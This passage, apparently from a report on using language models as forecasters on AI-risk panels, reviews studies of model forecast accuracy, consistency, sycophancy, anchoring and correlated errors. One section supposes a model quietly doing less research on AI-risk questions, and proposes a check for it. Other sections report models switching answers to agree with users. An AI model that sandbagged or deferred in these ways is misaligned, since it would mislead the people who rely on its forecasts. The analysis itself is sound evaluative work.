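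The experts were wrong about the present, so in principle somebody could have corrected them before the survey. A model with a search tool might help a panel in this way by collecting the latest test results, although in this case the researchers had to run the comparison themselves. A model that relies only on its training data is in a worse position than the experts, because those data end before its release and contain nothing about what it can do.

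### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

A year later, in September 2026, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Other forecasts had predicted later dates than LEAP's. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. The median of the 17 forecasts on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)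 was December 2035, though that question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

LEAP's 10% and 20% are less clearly wrong than they look, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and even 2030 is uncertain, because the institute took more than seven years to award the one prize it has given.

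If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", Mayland's 40% will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the median expert's 20% will get 0.64. If the institute is still deliberating, Mayland will get 0.16 and the median expert 0.04, so the forecaster who was closer about AI will have the worse score because of the committee's timetable.

The question's detailed terms don't excuse all the low forecasts. Some panellists wrote that current systems could not do creative mathematics of this kind, or that AI would first need an entirely new architecture. Many of those who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said the company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Mayland said this statement influenced his forecast most, and that he had to judge whether it was hype. A rival company seems to have solved the problem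 about 20 months after the statement. The chief executive had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but he was still much more accurate than most independent forecasters.

### What models have forecast about AI

AI and human forecasters made the same mistake about the Millennium problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Adding models to a human panel would not have improved that forecast, because the models erred in the same direction as the humans and by about the same amount. According to Alexander, some forecasting experts deny that AI is unusually hard to predict.

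The best-known test of models on long-range AI questions is now old. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 leading models of mid-2024 for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across a wide range of tasks, would exist by late 2030. The median answer was 12.5%. GPT-4o gave the highest, 47.6%, and Reka-Core the lowest, 3%. Davide and colleagues describe the median as close to the result of a published survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which put the chance at 10% by 2027.

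The two figures are for dates three years apart, so they match less closely than they seem to. A model could also have learned that "about 10%" is a respectable answer without weighing any evidence, because the survey was one of the most widely reported in the field and earlier surveys had given similar numbers. But if all 16 models had only been repeating the survey, their answers would have clustered around 10% rather than differing by a factor of 16.

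Davide and colleagues then had the models grade one another's forecasts. The grades were highly consistent, but that may only be because the models favour the same kinds of arguments. Finally, the researchers reweighted the models' forecasts to bring the combined forecast closer to the experts'. This would make sense for imitating experts, but an organiser who wants an independent signal should not do it, because it favours the models that add least to the experts' forecasts.

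A growing share of the text that language models can echo is also written by other models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of AGI forecasts, state that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the drafting, with people directing, checking and revising. Future models will probably train on this review, so if their forecasts agree with it, that may partly be because they are repeating what earlier models wrote.

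Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 study with current models, and there is little other evidence. Metaculus includes questions about artificial intelligence in its tournament but breaks the scores down by type of question, not by subject, so the bots' accuracy on AI questions is not public. In a demonstration apparently from late 2025, the software company Opper put the question *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?* to six models. All six answered "no", but a model that estimated a 40% chance would also have answered "no". Grok 4.1 Fast's explanation was that models struggled with new proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, although AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard there months earlier. Errors like this typically occur when a model's training data are older than the events.

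### Scientific advances and their dates

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, 1,141 of them in AI. They scored each model on advances that came after its training cutoff.

The models were good at choosing which of four technical approaches would produce an advance. GPT-5.4, the best of them, was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were no better than chance at predicting whether a stated result would appear by a certain date. GPT-5.4 got 49% of these questions right, and answering "no" every time would have been right for 57%. The questions are very narrow. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular kind of opioid-receptor drug strengthens pain relief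 in mice without side effects. Others described altered versions of real findings, and telling these from the real ones is not much like estimating the chance of a large cyberattack.

Models also predicted that advances would arrive later than they did, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Models may share the human habit of underestimating progress, but the test's design would produce some of this delay even in an unbiased forecaster, because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026 and left out those that took longer. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so its guesses could be early by a few months at most but late by many years.

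Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about events that have not yet happened. The best score on a test of operating a computer was 79.6% in April 2026, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. A system reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This fits the record of human forecasters, though it is only one question.

Across the models, date forecasts were much better for AI than for biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. Forecasts of whether a result would appear were close to chance in every field. Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, giving both the same background material. People were right 73% of the time about whether the result would appear, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. GPT-4o was already an old model by then. The people answered after the events had happened, and although the researchers told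 them to skip anything they recognised, vague memories probably helped them.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Language models do better on small technical questions about AI. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions. Half the proposals were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The researchers ran the experiments, 269 of which gave usable results, and asked five current language models to predict each result from the code and a description of the change.

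Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its R² was 0.49, so its predictions and the actual results shared about half their variation. Claude Fable 5.1 had an R² of 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38, while the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had 0.18 and 0.13. Difficulty varied a lot between tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

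Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. However, an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate large changes, because someone who knows only half of what determines a result should make cautious predictions. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope (the predicted change per unit of actual change) equals R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49.

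Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change. This comes to 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3, so actual changes tended to be smaller than the models predicted. A panel organiser who scaled the forecasts up because of the study's conclusion would make them worse.

The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an experienced engineer would have done better. The experiments were also small. A model that can predict which change will improve a dog-breed classifier may be no good at forecasting when AI systems will be able to run a laboratory.

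Models also know a good deal about which AI systems are strong. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), they correctly ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of named systems on a benchmark, where guessing would get half right. This agrees with Lorenz and Fritz's finding that most of the accuracy disappeared when they hid the systems' names. Such knowledge is useful to a risk panel, but it covers only systems that already exist.

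### Conditional questions

Risk panels depend on conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens. The AI-risk Delphi asked for probabilities under business as usual and under pragmatic mitigation, and the biosecurity study's 1.5% was conditional on new abilities. Sarma and colleagues want more questions like these, because a government cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance.

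Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a condition is. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think models are still worse at this than top superforecasters. They would not guess how models compare with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer in a few months.

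Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead, because people usually want a causal answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems are dangerous. Governments pass strict safety rules 80% of the time if the systems are dangerous and 20% of the time if they are harmless. If the systems are dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% without the rules and 10% with them. If they are harmless, the chance is zero.

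In this example the rules halve the risk. But a correct conditional forecast gives a 5% chance of catastrophe if governments pass the rules and about 1.2% if they don't, because governments mostly act when the systems are dangerous. The Delphi experts presumably read their two scenarios causally, comparing the same world with and without more effort. A model that answered the literal conditional could give a higher risk with more effort than without it, and either reading of the question would be defensible.

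One remedy is to add the hidden cause to the question, asking for separate forecasts for dangerous and harmless systems so that the benefit of the rules becomes visible. Ten such yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person about but only somewhat expensive to run through a model. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, but nobody has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This is one of the few ways to check a causal forecast, although a game has far fewer hidden causes than the world.

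### Questions settled by opinion

Some questions about AI can be resolved only if someone judges the outcome. LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

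These rules make it possible to score forecasts, but they also mean that a forecaster who answers LEAP's question is predicting the views of a few hundred specialists. A model that is very good at echoing experts would score well even if it knew nothing that they didn't.

Another approach is to look for early signs. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Models could be useful on such questions because their forecasts could be scored within a few years and both sides already agree that the answers matter. How far each answer should move the estimate of catastrophe would still be a matter of judgement.

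### Whether a model has a stake in the answer

People may object to a model on a risk panel for two separate reasons. It would be forecasting the dangers of systems like itself, and the company that built it shaped how it talks about those dangers.

The developer's influence is the more plausible of the two. Developers train their models in how to discuss contested subjects, and a developer might prefer estimates that reassure customers or ones that agree with its leaders' public warnings. Either preference would give every copy of the model the same bias. The highest AGI forecast in the 2024 study came from GPT-4o, whose developer, OpenAI, was founded to build AGI. That is suggestive at most, because the models differed in many other ways. To test for a developer's influence, researchers would have to compare models before and after the training that shapes their answers.

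There is less evidence that models favour themselves. Bansal and colleagues checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, and the difference was 0.01 standard deviations, effectively zero. But little depended on those predictions, and a model would have little reason to favour a particular change to a taxi-fare program.

A model could also put less work into questions about AI risk than into others. Good forecasting systems do a lot of research before they answer. If one searched less carefully on AI risk questions, its forecasts would still look normal, and its written reasons might not reveal the difference.

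An organiser could check for this by asking the model the same question twice, once as part of an AI safety study and once as, say, an insurance question, then comparing the answers and how much research the model did for each. If the results differ consistently, the organiser should not use the model's answer.

Human experts have interests too. Some LEAP panellists work in the AI industry, and their shares and salaries depend on AI doing well. Many safety researchers depend on funders who think AI is dangerous. Good Judgment defends superforecasters and sells their work. People with a stake can still be right, as the DeepMind forecast shows, and disinterested superforecasters forecast AI progress less accurately than company leaders. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and a panel made up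 of one company's model would have no such independence.

A human panel has some protection against bias because its members' interests differ and organisers can ask about them. Saeri and colleagues could have left out every panellist who worked for an AI company and checked whether the averages changed. The equivalent for a simulated panel is to run it on models from several developers, ideally in different countries, and report each model's answer separately. This would expose a bias that one company had trained into its model, but not one that all the companies share.

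## How the wording of a question moves the answer

Organisers can get different probabilities for the same event by changing how they ask about it. This happens with both people and models, so it is useful to compare how much each is affected.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, gave panellists three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option to answer "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer.

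One reader objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios was ambitious, which would push people towards expecting fast progress. A researcher on the project replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither side could show how much the list affected the answers, because there was no second version of the question with a fourth, slower option.

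Another problem is that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. They would then expect 18% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), nearly twice the chance they give rapid progress itself. One respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

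The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists. It defended the format by saying that the vote in 2030 will settle the question, whereas people could keep arguing about whether progress was "rapid". That is a fair reason, but we still can't tell from the correction what each respondent meant by their number.

The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw example odds, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so human panels do not set a high standard for consistency.

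### Whether a model's answers add up

The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this rule and nine others into tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked each model the related questions separately and counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 52% to 58% of the pairs of opposite questions, depending on the question set, and did about as badly when the two questions were paraphrases of each other.

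The scoring is stricter near 0% and 100%. Giving 1% to an event and 96% to its opposite scores about as badly as giving them 50% and 60%, although the first pair's total is off by only 3 points and the second's by 10. This strictness suits questions about catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 4% matters a great deal.

Models with more consistent answers were generally more accurate, but results on the test of opposites correlated with accuracy on questions from forecasting platforms and not on those written from news articles. The best guide to accuracy was a test of conditional questions, which checks that the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both happening. Adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

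Those were 2024 models, and the best current ones do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short files of evidence and asked for related probabilities in separate conversations. For a file about whether a textile plant would close, the models estimated the chance of closure directly, the chance that a newspaper reporting on it was careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper was careful and if it was careless. The last three estimates imply a chance of closure, which should match the direct one. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average.

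Potash also asked some questions in three neutral wordings to see whether the mismatches were random. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent overall. GLM's mismatches mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Many of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings, so asking again would not remove them. Longer reasoning didn't make either model more consistent.

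The models were almost perfectly consistent on simple calculations when the file stated every number. Most did worse when it used phrases such as "usually", and several were inconsistent about claims with several linked parts, even when it gave every number. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has even less information. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, came closer to this by asking 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether a student will pass an exam, without giving any statistics. They asked for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate questions. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110% on average. The totals were above 100% for 14 of the models, and below it for Claude Opus 4.6 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92%). When the question stated the true rate, the error disappeared.

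Most of these models give probabilities for success and failure that add up to more than 100%, which shows that they overrate whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the total doesn't measure optimism, because it would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped. On a risk panel, such a model would give a higher risk when asked for the chance of a catastrophe than when asked for the chance of avoiding one.

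Listing all the outcomes in one question can hide inconsistencies between a forecaster's probabilities. The AI-risk Delphi made panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, so their answers had to add up. Jhang (2026) compared separate and joint questions about combined events in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated "A and B" 2 to 3 points higher relative to B alone when each statement came in its own conversation than when they saw all the statements together.

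### Leading questions and the user's opinion

A question can also reveal which answer the person asking wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models that could reply only yes or no. The models agreed 48% of the time with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?". When the user said they had already settled on Luna, agreement rose an average of 24 points above the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

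Many recent models resist agreeing when a user adds "right?", perhaps because their developers trained them against obvious fishing for agreement, but they still go along with a user who sounds unsure or has already decided. Agreement also depended on how the neutral question was worded. It was 31% when the question named both options and 71% when it was "Should I go with Luna?". These questions are matters of taste, and a forecast based on evidence should change less with the wording.

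Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used factual questions instead. They added a statement supporting an answer the model would not otherwise have given, and varied who made it. When the user made the statement, Claude Opus 5 switched to that answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time. The rates rose to 27% and 98% when the statement came from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Telling the models that the user would never see their answer made little difference, so the switching doesn't seem to have been an attempt to please the user.

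In a Delphi that includes models, the feedback between rounds is a claim from a group of experts, the kind of statement that moves models most. A model like Sonnet 5 would probably adopt the panel's view and add nothing. Opus 5 would keep its own answer, but it would also ignore good corrections, since half of the statements in the experiment supported the right answer. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to learn from reliable sources.

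The way a risk is described also affects the answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), researchers gave seven models decisions in which the same probabilities appeared as gains or as losses. Changing the description altered the advice more than repeating the same question did, and the effect persisted when the researchers rewrote the questions in a conversational style. A risk panel faces this problem whenever the writer of a briefing has to choose between "90% of attacks fail" and "10% of attacks succeed".

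### A number in the prompt

People's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen, even a random one. Psychologists call this anchoring. Jhang tested six model set-ups on questions with known numerical answers. Before each estimate, the model had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a number from a random generator. That number was one and a half times the true answer in one version and two thirds of it in the other, so the high number was 2.25 times the low one.

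Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely differed between the high number and the low one. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave estimates about 3% higher after the high number. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, roughly copied the number, and its estimates were more than twice as large after the high one.

The strong models may have resisted anchoring only because they knew the answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a 2026 study of how anchoring works inside models, cites earlier work in which models that were unsure of their answer were still easy to anchor, even when the answer was right. No model can be sure of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so good results on factual questions are weak evidence that models would resist anchoring when forecasting AI risk.

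It would also be a mistake for a model to ignore every number in its prompt. On ForecastBench's market questions, the market price is the most useful single piece of information provided, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The 25% starting figure in the malware workshop was neither random nor a measured fact. The organiser of a study like that can lower the starting figure to 15% and see how much the estimates change. If they fall by 10 points at every level of AI capability, the model is mostly adding a fixed amount to the organiser's number.

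### Shared misreadings

Suppose the wording of a question shifts each of 20 experts' forecasts by about 10 points, some upwards and some downwards at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the panel's average is off by about 10 ÷ √20, or 2.2 points. If 20 copies of one model misread the question in the same way, their average is off by the full 10 points. The experts' misreadings also widen the spread of their answers, so readers can see that something is wrong, while the copies agree with one another and look reliable.

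That case against models is only half right, because people also often misread questions in the same way. Random errors that cancel out could not have produced the medians of 5% and 1 in 15 million. A human panel does, however, have members who complain. It took a few stubborn outside readers to find the fault in LEAP's question by comparing the report with the questionnaire.

The best defence of models is that organisers can cheaply measure how much wording changes their answers. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, 50 wordings of all 24 risks in the AI-risk Delphi would cost about $3, though a system that searches the web for every answer would cost far more. Nobody could put that many wordings to human panellists. Organisers can split a human panel at random and give each half a different wording, but a small panel will reveal only large effects. With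 34 experts whose answers typically lie 20 points from the average, the two halves would have to differ by about 14 points to rule out chance.

Averaging over many wordings works when the variation is noise, but not when the wordings amount to different questions. In the ransomware study, most of the personas counted victims who paid nothing, while the human experts did not. If half of an organiser's wordings led to answers of $550,000 and half to $165,000, the average would be about $360,000, which would be the wrong answer to both questions. The organiser should look at the separate answers before averaging them, and rewrite the question if they fall into two groups.

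Asking a model for several estimates in one reply does not replace asking the question in several wordings, because its effect varies by model. In Jhang's anchoring test, asking for five weighted estimates at once made Qwen3-8B copy the random number much less but made gpt-oss-120b follow it more.

### A test to run before a study

An organiser could check a question in an afternoon:

1. Write three versions: a neutral one, a reversed one that asks for the chance that the event will not happen, and a reordered one that lists the answer options or levels of harm in the opposite order.
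2. Put each version to each base model at least ten times, in separate conversations, so that the model never sees two versions together.
3. Subtract the reversed answers from 100%, then average the answers to each version.
4. Compare the largest gap between versions with the variation among repeated answers to a single version. A gap no bigger than that variation may be noise.
5. Compare the same gap with the range of the middle half of the experts' first-round answers, and with the distance between the model's answer and the experts' median.

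The reversed version needs careful wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negative questions can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses "Is it false that…?" as a more neutral form. The reordered version is worth including because recent experiments provide little evidence about the effect of order. Jhang, for example, listed the option in question first in about half of the everyday dilemmas, which balances the effect of order but doesn't measure it.

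Suppose the middle half of the experts' answers runs from 5% to 25%, with a median of 15%. A model gives 6% to the neutral version, 93% to the reversed one (which implies 7%) and 5% to the reordered one. Its answers differ by at most 2 points and are about 9 points below the experts' median, so the disagreement is real and worth investigating. A second model gives 6%, 80% (which implies 20%) and 8%. Its answers differ by up to 14 points, ranging from well below the experts' median to above it, so the organiser should not report them as a dissenting view.

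Comparison with the experts' range is too easy a test when experts disagree as widely as they do about extinction. Distance from the median is a stricter test. For very small probabilities, the organiser should also compare odds instead of percentage points, because a move from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, as does a move from 50% to 75%.

A model can pass the test and still forecast badly. A model that answers 50% to everything passes perfectly, and so does one that has learned that 10% is the usual figure for AI catastrophe and repeats it however the organiser words the question.

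## Whether models narrow the range of views

Several models can each give the same answer however a question is worded, yet agree with one another only because they make the same mistakes. An organiser who fills a panel's seats with models from different companies is assuming that the models make different mistakes.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, the study compared 349 models. Two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

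On the first set, two models' mistakes matched about 2 percentage points more often if the models shared a developer. Accuracy had a larger effect. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched its partner's mistakes over 5 points more often, regardless of who built either model. An organiser who picks the best model from each company will therefore tend to pick models that make the same mistakes.

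Random guessing is a weak baseline because multiple-choice tests include wrong answers meant to be tempting, and human experts fall for the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 yes/no forecasting questions from Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

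The number is less damning than it looks, because two forecasters' errors on a yes/no question are measured against the same outcome, and the outcome accounts for most of the error. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two people who know nothing about them independently pick random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The human figure is a fair comparison only if it was calculated in the same way, and the economists' errors discussed earlier had correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

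Spiro's figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts gives a Brier score of about 0.150 (lower is better), a 7% improvement on the 0.161 scored by Claude, the best single model. The Metaculus community scored 0.084. These were older models working from one short prompt, but the modest gain from adding a second and third company's model fits the other evidence.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain why the gain is so modest. They had pairs of open-weight models judge true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.26 when they came from different families (such as Llama and Qwen) and 0.36 when they came from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 8.9% across families and 9.8% within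 them. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 17.5% would lower that chance about as much. So a slightly more accurate model from the same family can be as useful a second opinion as one from a rival company.

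When combining models, one with unusual training can be a better choice. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points on Metaculus's scale. Adding an open-weight model with extra training on forecasting questions gained about 2.7 points. On its own, that model was about as accurate as the others, but its forecasts were less like theirs.

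### Two studies of one World Cup

Two research teams tested models' predictions on the 2026 football World Cup, whose results no model could have seen in training. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict all 104 matches, giving each model web search and as much reasoning as its developer allowed. The models agreed on the outcome of 76% of the matches. Their majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best single model and 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite.

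The vote got 68 of the 104 matches right, the best model got 69, and picking the favourite got 67. Wang and colleagues conclude that voting adds nothing. The vote did beat the average model, which got about 66.5 right, and nobody knew before the tournament which model would come first. But a gain of one or two matches could easily be luck.

They also describe the models as too cautious, because each predicted 8 to 14 draws and there were 27. This criticism seems mistaken, because the models had to name one result per match and a draw is seldom the most likely one. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have predicted few draws.

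Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, also asked four models for probabilities. The four had the same favourite in 92% of matches. Their unanimous picks were right roughly two thirds of the time, while each model alone was right 65% to 68% of the time. Seeing all four agree therefore gave a reader hardly more reason for confidence than asking one.

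The most likely explanation is that the models all read the same betting odds. Each model's probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and none had a better Brier score than the market. Gemini's probabilities were close to the odds although only 12% of its forecasts mentioned them. Either Gemini used the odds without citing them, or ordinary football news leads to similar probabilities. A risk panel would have the same trouble telling whether a model's estimate was independent or repeated an existing forecast.

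### Simulated people vary less than real ones

Researchers first noticed this narrowing in simulated opinion surveys. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions in the roles of American respondents. The average answers were close to those of real people, but the simulated answers varied less, which a check of the averages alone would have missed.

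Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a larger gap with newer models. The study compared models with 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discussed subjects such as climate policy and bioethics. Participants rated statements and ranked policy options before and after the discussion. Flechtner gave the same questionnaires to groups of five model instances and measured the average distance between two members' answers. The distance was 18.8 for people before the discussion and about 6.5 for models, roughly a third as much. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached 9.5, about half the human figure.

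A narrow range of answers to these questions leaves out positions that real people hold, but it doesn't make a group inaccurate, because the questions are about values. On an AI risk panel, the omissions would probably be greatest for questions like how bad a "global collapse of democracy" is compared with a million deaths, where the answer depends on what the panellist cares about.

In a small pilot, Flechtner used personas to try to widen the models' range of views. Lorenz and Fritz found that job titles do little to separate instances of one model, but Flechtner's personas were much more specific. Flechtner sorted the real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona from each cluster's values. The distance between members rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. Perhaps it rose so far because a persona written from a cluster's defining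 views leaves out the doubts and half-agreements of the people in it.

The spread of a simulated panel can be a third of the human spread or 1.5 times the human spread, depending on how the organisers write the prompts. The spread is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the subject is.

### Discussion among models

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran a simplified Delphi process with groups of three models on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model forecast alone, then saw all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. The group's answer was the median.

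Each group contained either one instance of GPT-5, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three instances of one of these models. Its members either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. The table shows the groups' log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

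| Group | Information | Log loss before discussion | Log loss after | Could chance easily explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | No (p = 0.017) |
| Three different models | Split between them | 0.475 | 0.453 | Yes (p = 0.18) |
| One model three times | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | Yes (p = 0.14) |
| One model three times | Split between them | 0.517 | 0.525 | Yes (p = 0.72) |

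Discussion helped the groups of different models a little but did not help the groups of copies, which got slightly worse. The fall in log loss from 0.501 to 0.481 means that the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, so even the one significant result is shaky.

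Before any discussion, the groups of different models were already ahead of the groups of copies by 0.024 and 0.042, as the first column of scores shows. An organiser would gain at least as much by choosing different models as by having them talk.

Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each model held different information, as Delphi's theory implies. It didn't, but the test was a poor one. The information they supplied didn't significantly improve the first-round forecasts either, so the models had little useful information to share. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites other work in which models with separate evidence herded less and revised their forecasts more than models with the same evidence.

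During discussion in Flechtner's groups, the distance between members' answers fell by 1.2 in the human assemblies and rose by about 0.3 among the models. The models began so close together that they had little to reconcile, so their lack of convergence is weak evidence of independence. In the transcripts they were polite, built on one another's points and rarely defended incompatible positions. With the strongly differing personas, the models came to agree more about which considerations mattered, but their policy rankings barely changed.

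### Who changes their mind, and in which direction

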